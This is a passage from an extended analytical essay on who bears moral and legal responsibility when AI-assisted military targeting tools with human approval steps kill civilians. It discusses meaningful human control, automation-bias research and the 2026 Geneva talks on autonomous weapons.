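The comparison works only if someone has measured both risks, and Maven's published accuracy figures don't help measure them. The villagers can also complain to the council that governs them and built the dam, whereas civilians in an enemy country usually have no say over the army attacking them. A limit on errors per strike also doesn't limit the number of strikes.

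### Is there a gap at all?

The philosopher Michael Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) that there is no gap in responsibility, because a machine either is a moral agent or is not. If it is, it carries responsibility like anyone else, and people might wrong it by switching it off or sending it to war. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible, to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen it, the death was an accident, like any other caused by faulty equipment. He sees no moral difference between a decision procedure written in software and the same procedure carried out by an office full of clerks.

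Sparrow would answer that child soldiers fall between Robillard's two categories. Simpson and Müller reply convincingly with the example of Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in northern Uganda and forced them to fight. Nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out, because they armed children who were not competent to use weapons. An army that deploys a machine unfit to choose targets is negligent in the same way.

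A reader commenting on Robillard's essay points out that even if someone is always responsible in principle, a long line of programmers, testers, suppliers and officers can make it very hard to work out who. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that institutions should assign responsibility in advance instead of reconstructing it afterwards. He separates criminal punishment, compensation, damage to a career, and public disapproval, which need not all fall on the same person. For example, a contractor might have to compensate the victims while the commander loses a promotion.

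Smith judges fairness with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. People should choose the rules without knowing whether they will be the company's chief executive, a politician, or the young lieutenant who has to decide whether to use the weapon. Nobody choosing this way would let all the consequences fall on the lieutenant. Smith, who has taught ethics to future naval officers, adds that defence consultants use combat simulations to help shape tactics and purchases, and that the ones he saw contained no civilians. The officers who later receive the equipment had no part in the choice to leave civilians out.

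His scheme needs armies and contractors willing to enforce it. The paper *A Moral Bind?* questions whether a related proposal by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard is feasible, given the incentives inside militaries. That is a reason to expect responsible people to escape the consequences, but it does not show that nobody was responsible.

For current software, then, the responsibility gap is much narrower than Sparrow feared. Wood (2024) argues that in almost every case some human is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon. So an approver isn't needed just to ensure that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. The important question for the engineer is whether the approver's decision reduces her own responsibility.

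### When a later decision breaks the link

The best argument that an approving person changes who is responsible comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose 1959 book on causation distinguished causes from background conditions. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but people call only the match the cause, because oxygen is always there. Another person's decision can likewise take over as the cause of a harm, which lawyers call an intervening act. According to Oxford Royale's student guide *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, the act must be "free, voluntary and informed" to break the chain from an earlier contributor to the harm. Summers reports in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychology experiments support both of the theory's principles, abnormality and choice.

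Suppose the officer watches ten seconds of clear video, sees that the men are loading hay, and approves the attack because he hates them. He has all the facts and plenty of time, and nothing has pushed him towards his choice. The engineers gave him a location, but he is the one who kills the men. Blaming the engineers would be unfair if they had no reason to expect an officer to do this.

The earlier person can still be responsible when a later person's choice breaks the chain of causation. John Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a man who pays another to kill his enemy. In law, the hired man is the principal and the man who paid him is the accomplice, regardless of who is more to blame. An engineer who knows that the officer uses the tool to hunt farm workers and keeps improving it for him is likewise complicit in the killings.

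In the original strike, the officer believed he was attacking a launcher and acted without malice. Several things could mean that his approval was not a free and informed decision to kill the men who died.

The person who approved the strike may not have known that the target was three men and a load of hay. If the designer's screen showed him only a still with a coloured box over the lorry, he chose to attack what he thought was a launcher. He pressed the button voluntarily, but he did not know the fact that made the attack wrong.

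The person who approved the strike may not have had time to assess the target. If he has four seconds for each target, with forty more waiting and a commander asking why the queue is so long, he is only technically free to reject what the software nominates.

The software may also have shaped the approving person's judgement. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) points out that a recommendation that arrives before a person has thought about the case can frame all the thinking that follows. Wood distinguishes tools that extend a person's will from tools to which people offload it. He argues that someone who simply defers to a decision-support system has no meaningful control, even if a human makes every choice to strike.

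Wood concludes that an autonomous weapon can leave people with more control than a tool with an approval step. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. Its operator knows this, so he keeps it away from farms and building sites, or launches it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. He cannot recall it after launch, but he has thought about what it might hit. The example is a useful reminder that an approval step does not guarantee control, but Wood compares a careful operator with a careless approver. An officer who approves each strike could choose the area and time just as carefully and also check each vehicle. Wood himself says that not all decision-support systems make people offload their judgement, and that design and training affect whether they do.

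Finally, the engineers may have been able to foresee the officer's mistake. Courts have been more willing to treat a deliberate act than a careless one as breaking the chain of causation. This makes sense because a tired officer is much easier to foresee than a murderous one. People often accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, and an engineer who builds an approval screen ought to know that. If she designs it as though every officer will be alert at the end of a twelve-hour shift, she takes the risk that a tired one will approve a strike he should have rejected.

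### What is left of the engineer's share

The table below applies these points to five versions of the strike. The men are farm workers in the first four, and the target is a real launcher in the last.

| What happens at the approval step | Does the approval break the link? | What the engineers still answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The officer sees who the men are and approves out of malice | Yes | Nothing, unless they had reason to expect it |
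| The officer has clear video and enough time but barely looks | No, because such lapses are foreseeable | Errors they could have found and fixed, and the limits they failed to disclose |
| The officer sees a still in which the box covers the hay | No | A large share, which falls mainly on the designer who chose the still |
| Commanders allow four seconds per target | No | Their own errors, and more if they built the tool for that pace |
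| The officer correctly identifies a launcher, but his side is fighting an unjust war | It makes him the killer, but does not excuse those who knowingly helped | Contributing to an unjust war, as far as they knew or should have known |

Approval can reduce what the engineers answer for by preventing deaths. Suppose the detector produces 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong. The number of wrongful strikes is the number of wrong nominations multiplied by the share that the officers miss:

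Wrongful strikes = wrong nominations × (1 − catch rate)

If officers catch 80% of the errors, the army makes 20 wrongful strikes for every 1,000 nominations. If they catch 50%, it makes 50, and if they catch 10%, it makes 90. An engineer who learns from testing that officers catch only half of the errors can expect about 50 wrongful strikes per 1,000 nominations, even though she cannot know which people will die. Like Himmelreich's commander, she is responsible for a risk that she helped create.

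An engineer can also reasonably rely on the officer. A bridge designer does not have to make a bridge strong enough for every lorry if a sign gives the weight limit and drivers usually obey it. Similarly, the engineer may accept a less accurate detector if the army has agreed to give officers good video and a full minute for each target, but she needs some evidence that it does so. A line in the user manual telling officers to verify every target is not enough if she knows they don't have time.

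When an error gets past both the trainer and the officer, the officer's guilt does not reduce the trainer's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount. The three men would probably have lived if the trainer had tested the detector on farm lorries, and they would also have lived if the officer had looked for two more seconds. Each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the deaths, but this excuses neither of them. Gardner notes that the law also recognises this: when an employee wrongfully injures someone, the employer may be responsible in addition to the employee.

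Smith separates compensation from punishment. The three families can receive only a limited amount of compensation, so if the contractor pays all of it, the officer owes nothing. But an inquiry that finds the officer negligent still has to examine what the trainer knew about lorries.

### The moral crumple zone

Inquiries often stop at the person nearest the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that he had little control over. Elish calls the operator a moral crumple zone because he absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

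One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve that should have closed stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps it needed. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

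The operators made the accident worse, but they had acted on false information from a control room that other people had designed, in a plant whose managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. A presidential commission recognised some of these wider failures and recommended better design for human operators, but it still wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without the human failures, the accident would have been minor.

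An approver can easily end up in the same position. When investigators open the log after the farm workers die, it shows the officer's name and the time he pressed "approve", but not the designer's decision two years earlier to replace the video with a still to save bandwidth. Elish argues that a system can turn its operator into a crumple zone by accident, so the designer need not have intended this.

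Elish's cases show how blame can fall on an operator, but not how often it does. In an army, it may also fall on no one. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. The approval step lets a commander tell the families that an officer approved the strike, and the officer can tell them that the software identified a launcher.

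An engineer who builds an approval step that she knows cannot work does something worse than make a mistake. She deprives the people under attack of a check that might have saved them. She also wrongs the officer by helping to set him up to take the blame for deaths he had no real chance of preventing. Sparrow thought it gravely unjust to punish a commander for what a machine did outside his control, and a sham approval step both creates that injustice and hides it.

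A sham approval step can be more dangerous than none, because it also misleads commanders, who may trust it and order riskier strikes. If the tool openly fired by itself, they would know they had to restrict where and when to use it, as Wood's operator did.

An officer who catches only one wrong nomination in ten still saves some people, so removing even this weak check would make things worse if nothing else changed. But it is dishonest to present the check as better than it is. An engineer can avoid this by measuring the catch rate and reporting it to the customer, and by logging what the officer saw and for how long. If investigators can see that he had one blurred still and four seconds to decide, they will find it much harder to blame only him.

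### What the law adds

Commanders are easier to hold legally responsible than engineers are. A commander who knowingly orders an attack on civilians commits a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, he can also be liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and did not do what he reasonably could to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its military law has long recognised some form of command responsibility. US Army doctrine, as Himmelreich quotes it, makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do".

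That principle covers more than criminal liability. A detector cannot commit a crime, and an officer who honestly mistook a lorry for a launcher has usually not committed a war crime either, even if he was careless. The commander may then have no subordinate's crime to answer for. Criminal law therefore leaves a wider gap in responsibility than morality does, and requiring approval does not close it if the approver is honestly mistaken.

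Engineers and company directors can be liable for aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires the helper to act for the purpose of making the crime easier. Other international courts have found it enough that the helper knew the help would assist the crime. In 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because they knew what the gas was for. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the sales. Under the knowledge test, an engineer who tunes a detector for attacks that she knows are aimed at civilians could be at risk, but one whose detector sometimes mistakes lorries for launchers almost certainly would not be.

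American law also gives military suppliers strong protection against claims for damages. In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

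- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The last condition matches the moral argument quite well, since a contractor that hid the detector's failures in snow would lose a defence it could have kept by disclosing them. A company that designs its own general platform and sells it to the army more or less finished may find the first condition harder to meet. But the defence concerns who pays damages, and a contractor could satisfy all three conditions while supplying software for an unjust war.

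American law also bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime, and in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court extended that protection to military suppliers. The case arose from an attack in July 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis air-defence system, and its captain had authorised the attack believing that the airliner was a hostile military aircraft. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, but the court rejected both sets of claims. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

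## What makes a person's control over a strike meaningful

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation of the attack on the Iranian airliner, found that the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. There was a human in the loop, because the captain was free to hold fire, but he did not know that the target was an airliner.

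"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for what approving a strike requires beyond a person pressing a button. People who use the term disagree about what else is required, and some think a person can have such control without approving individual strikes.

### Article 36's three conditions

The phrase first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group that takes its name from the treaty article requiring states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The group set three conditions:

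- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested this object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do at once and later.
- **Action.** A person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The group later added that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

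Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, criticises all three conditions in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. She argues that the first adds nothing, because the law of war already obliges attackers to gather this information. That is largely true, but the law requires only what is feasible, and a commander who allows four seconds per target leaves time to gather very little. Article 36 also wants the operator to know why the software picked this object, a requirement that the software's designers must meet as much as the officer.

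She objects to the second condition, arguing that waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Her argument is strong for the Phalanx, whose crew has seconds to stop a missile. It is much weaker when the target is a launcher parked behind a barn, where looking for another minute may do no harm.

Trabucco also says that accountability comes after the attack and so does not affect how the system behaves. An officer who expects to explain a decision, though, will probably take more care over it if he has the time.

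### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a firmer basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A shopper who would put a bottle back if she learned it was poisoned has a kind of control over what she buys that a sleepwalker lacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from one person's mind to a system of people and machines.

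Their first condition is tracking, which means that the arrangement must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the people and the result. For the drone-video tool, the arrangement includes the detector, the screen, the officer and the unit that fires. One can test whether it tracks a reason by imagining different facts. Would the strike have stopped if the vehicle had been a farm lorry, or if it had been a real launcher but a school bus had pulled up beside it?

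Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly blame them for those effects.

An arrangement can meet one condition and fail the other. A commander who lays landmines may know exactly what they do and accept full responsibility, but the mines will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier, so they don't track the reason to spare the child. A different weapon might reliably avoid firing near civilians even though nobody in the army that bought it understands how it works or feels responsible for it.

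The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. The officer may want to clear his queue before the end of the shift, while his commander wants every launcher destroyed before tomorrow's advance, and the law requires both to spare farm workers. A system could track the commander's aim very well but the law badly. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ranked reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver's wish to turn left, for example, is closer than society's wish for safe roads. The ranking helps to identify whose reasons a system follows, but somebody still has to judge which reasons it should follow.

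### Ten minutes with the video, four seconds with a score

Suppose the officer has ten minutes to assess the lorry that the detector scored at 0.9, and can watch the original drone footage. He rewinds it and sees the lorry leave a farm. He asks for a closer view, which shows three men loading hay, so he rejects the nomination. If the footage had shown a launcher, he would have had time to ask what it was doing, who lived nearby and whether another weapon would endanger fewer of them.

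In a second version, he has four seconds, a coloured box and the score.

| Condition | Ten minutes and the source video | Four seconds and a score |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Met, if he also knows the mission and what the weapon will do | Not met |
| Positive action | Met | Met |
| Accountability | Met | Met on paper, because the log has his name in it |
| Tracking | Largely met, because the hay stops the strike | Not met, because the strike depends on the score |
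| Tracing | Met, if he knows where the detector tends to fail | Not met by him, though perhaps by the commander who set the pace |

The hurried officer meets two of Article 36's conditions. These are the easiest for a contractor to show an inspector, because the log records who pressed "approve".

The result for tracing is less obvious, because one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. The condition may hold even when the officer understands nothing, provided that his commander knew how the detector fails and chose the four-second limit anyway. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it does not protect the farm workers. An approval step can be called a safeguard only if the arrangement meets both conditions.

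The officer also needs useful information, not just time. If all he has is a still image with a box over the hay, he would learn no more in ten minutes than in four seconds. He also needs permission to say no. If commanders question every rejection and never question an approval, he will learn that approving causes him less trouble.

An engineer can test for tracking before the tool goes into service by showing officers 200 recorded nominations that all scored 0.9, half of them launchers and half farm lorries. Suppose that officers with ten minutes per nomination reject 85 of the lorries and 5 of the launchers, while officers with four seconds reject 20 of the lorries and 15 of the launchers. The gap between the two rejection rates is 80 percentage points for the first group and only 5 for the second, so what the vehicle is strongly affects the first group's decisions and barely affects the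 second's. The catch rate by itself could mislead her, because an officer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

This test covers only one reason, the difference between a launcher and a lorry. To learn whether the arrangement responds to danger to civilians, she would need footage of real launchers with and without people nearby, and officers who have read the rules of engagement. Experiments on people who check a machine's advice give her some idea of what to expect.

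### Control before the strike

Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to approve each strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately allow for control without a person operating the weapon. Other writers go further and argue that the debate pays too much attention to the last person in the chain.

Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone prompts an operator to authorise a strike. He is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone attacks without his answer and kills six noncombatants. She thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, because developers built the drone and a planner allowed it to strike in remote areas.

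Someone also decided that the drone should strike if nobody answered, and the six people died as a result. If the developers had made silence mean "no", as in the drone-video tool, the operator's hesitation would have saved those people. The scenario supports Trabucco's point about designers and also shows that requiring actual approval can prevent deaths.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* sets out this view in more detail. It describes human control as a series of judgements over the life of a system:

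- Engineers choose the learning method and the training data, and decide how the screen presents the results.
- Commanders decide whether to use the system at all, and can confine it to an area, a period or a category of target.
- Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it when it goes wrong.

On this account, operators in some ways have the least control of the three, because fatigue, overload and the machine's speed limit what they can do. The essay calls them the final safeguard but not the only one.

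S. Kate Devitt makes a related proposal in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt suggests that a commander could sign an "advance control directive", much as a patient signs an advance care directive telling doctors what to do if she later cannot speak for herself. The commander would work out carefully beforehand what an autonomous system may do in situations that will unfold too fast, or too slowly, for a person to supervise, and would then be responsible for what the system did under the directive.

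The comparison with medicine is helpful on timing, since a careful decision made in advance can be better than a rushed one. It is less helpful on consent, because the patient accepts a risk to herself, while the commander accepts one for people who live in the search area and have never heard of the directive.

On the embedded view, the trainer who sets the detector's threshold and the designer who chooses a still over a video exercise control over strikes, even if they have never seen a battlefield. Trabucco notes that people may respond differently to a screen showing a 95% chance that the target is an enemy than to one emphasizing the 5% chance that it isn't. The designer has to choose one, and so cannot say that the officer alone controls the strike.

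Trabucco denies that meaningful control is found at any single stage, and also that all the stages simply add up to it. She does not claim that the engineers' good judgement is already in the code and the approval step can go, though a contractor might draw that convenient conclusion.

That caution is reasonable because engineers and planners make decisions about types of cases, without knowing whom a particular strike would hit. The trainer can train the detector on thousands of images of farm lorries, and the commander can forbid its use near villages, but only someone looking at a particular lorry could find out that three men are loading it with hay beside a road where launchers have been hidden.

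How much an army loses by dropping human approval therefore depends on how much it can know in advance. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against warships in an empty stretch of ocean already knows most of what matters, which isn't true over farmland at harvest time, when people may be working in the fields. The embedded view is right that design and command provide a great deal of control, and an approval step cannot make up for failures at those stages. But that does not show that design and command can replace approval wherever civilians may be present.

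### Different levels for different settings

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give human control three purposes. A person should catch malfunctions before they lead to wrongful attacks, be accountable for violations of the law, and ensure that humans make the decisions about life and death. In their model, how much control this requires depends on the mission, the surroundings and the weapon.

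To describe the options, they use a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

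Human approval puts the drone-video tool at level 3, in the middle of the scale. Level 1 is stricter because a person starts from the situation and works towards a target, with no recommendation framing his thinking.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the top two levels of human control by default and permit less only where states have agreed that less is enough. For example, a veto might be enough for a purely defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx. States would then not have to choose between banning the Phalanx and permitting every weapon that works the same way.

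It also has a weakness, because somebody has to classify the setting, and settings change. The Vincennes was under a civilian air route, and its captain was fighting Iranian gunboats, so he was inclined to see the approaching aircraft as part of the fight. A rule that relaxes control for defensive weapons would have relaxed it that day, because Aegis was defending the ship against aircraft, even though a more careful look would have saved the airliner.

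An engineer who accepts this approach has to build more than an "approve" button. The tool needs several modes and a lock that restricts the fast one to the settings that justify it. For example, the fast mode might accept only objects flying faster than a certain speed, so an officer hunting vehicles could not switch to it when the queue grew long. Such locks are easy to write in software, but the next update could just as easily remove them.

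### The charge of vagueness

Critics also complain that "meaningful" doesn't tell anyone what to do. Just Security reports that many people consider the phrase "meaningful human control" vague, impractical and misunderstood. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, suggested in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase was popular partly because it was vague, since governments that disagreed about nearly everything else could all support it. She proposed treating the existing law of war as a floor, so that no reading of the phrase could leave civilians with less protection than they already have.

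A vague legal standard can still work. The law of war also forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions. It took military manuals, lawyers and courts decades to make those terms somewhat more precise, and there is not yet an agreed text on "meaningful human control" to interpret.

For an engineer, the practical danger is that a vague phrase doesn't commit the customer to anything. A contractor could put "meaningful human control" in a brochure for the four-second version of the drone-video tool, and nobody could prove it wrong. She can do better by replacing the phrase with requirements that someone can check. The specification might require original video for every nomination, a minimum viewing time, and a stated catch rate on planted farm lorries. It might also let the officer reject a target without giving a reason. People will argue about whether sixty seconds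 of viewing is enough, but they will be arguing about a specific requirement.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". In a paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, that no single level of judgment suits every context, and that the policy does not require manual control of the weapon.

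A commander can therefore satisfy the directive by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service, but the review does not require a person to approve each target. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

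An employer may be right when it assures an engineer that its product complies with the directive, even if no one approves each strike the weapon makes. Some company contracts also cite the directive, and citing it doesn't guarantee that a person approves each strike either.

As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published the update that the June memorandum ordered. Tan would prefer updating the existing definitions to overhauling them completely. A law passed in December 2023 requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so a revision should not stay entirely secret.

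Congress has been considering its own rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

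How much human control the law requires will depend on its final wording. A commander who orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a valley has authority over the use of force and bears ultimate responsibility for it, but may never see a target. Congress used tighter language for nuclear weapons in the defence act for 2025, which states as American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use them. A similar clause for conventional strikes would come much closer to requiring approval, although one positive action could still cover a whole patrol unless the clause said "each engagement".

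### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Most governments want international rules. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the group's chair in a United Nations transcript. The convention's review conference then met from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

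Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it should. The conference's Swiss president suggested a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, while about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The legal news service Jurist reported that, halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the coalition's worldwide count as 130, with only about a dozen states against.

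The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was sufficient. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the American delegation wanted guidelines and proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both countries are also developing these weapons and want to avoid restrictions, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

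The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every attack, even when a machine chooses the target, so an army that lets a machine bomb farm workers cannot defend itself by saying that no treaty mentions machines. But the law places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, without specifying how many engagements one decision may cover or whether anybody has to look at each target. An approval requirement would add to the law on both points. The Red Cross also holds that existing law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

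The convention works by consensus, so one state can block anything. On the Monday, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts.

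On the final night, the majority failed to keep the wording it wanted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter by the advocacy group Lex International, traces the successive drafts. A "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that states that had wanted a treaty accepted this because they feared leaving with nothing.

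Under the mandate the conference adopted, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). That is fair only in the narrow sense that the group, which previously worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", now has to draft the instrument itself. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The states that blocked a treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

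Even the treaty that most states wanted might not have covered the drone-video tool. The expert group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers only weapons that can engage a target without human intervention, which is why some delegations worried about rubber-stamping. A ban on weapons that kill without a human's final order would stop a contractor from removing the officer, but it would not guarantee that he had ten minutes to decide or could see the hay.

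Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second ban resembles the tracing condition, and if states applied it to decision support, it would cover the engineers as well as the officer. States have agreed to no such bans, so a contractor who designs a targeting tool in 2027 will have no international rule on whether anyone must approve each strike, or on how closely that person must review it.

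## How well people check a machine's targets

International rules don't yet require officers to examine each target closely, so the protection their approval gives depends on how people respond to a machine's advice. Psychologists began studying this decades ago, mostly in cockpits and hospitals. Several teams have recently run experiments with soldiers and cadets.

The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers commission errors and omission errors. An officer makes a commission error if he approves an attack on a farm lorry because the detector labelled it a launcher. He makes an omission error if he overlooks a school bus because the software did not flag it.

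People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This can be just as deadly, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes gave their captain a report that contradicted correct data from the ship's Aegis combat system.

### Early experiments and the Patriot

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. These volunteers did worse at monitoring than those without the computer. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

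Missy Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, described a similar problem in 2004 with software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators tended to accept the software's recommendations even when they were wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, cites her work as evidence that automation bias gets worse when people have less time to decide.

Adding a second person does not necessarily help. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study in which some flight crews received wrong automated cues. These crews made the wrong choice more often, and talked less before making it, than crews who had only a paper checklist.

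During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The US Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. Soon afterwards, an officer ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged and shot down a second friendly aircraft. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the officer either did not know that the system would engage automatically or forgot under pressure.

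### Advice that people cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested volunteers playing a drone operator. In each round they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

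In the laboratory, 135 people got 72.1% of their first answers right. When the robot gave a different answer, they reversed theirs in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Another 423 people did the task online. They reversed their answer in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Online volunteers reversed 67.9% of disputed answers when the robot looked and behaved like a person, and 65.1% when it was a plain machine that replied in a text box. The volunteers' own confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept a disputed answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed theirs.

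Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. A volunteer could study the returning image for as long as he liked, but he could not check the symbol because it had gone. The experiment therefore has little relevance to an officer with ten minutes of good drone footage, but more to one who has only a still with a coloured box over the hay. It suggests that giving the second officer longer to look at the still would not help much.

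### Experience with AI

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, using a task in which people could check the suggestions they were given. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their own.

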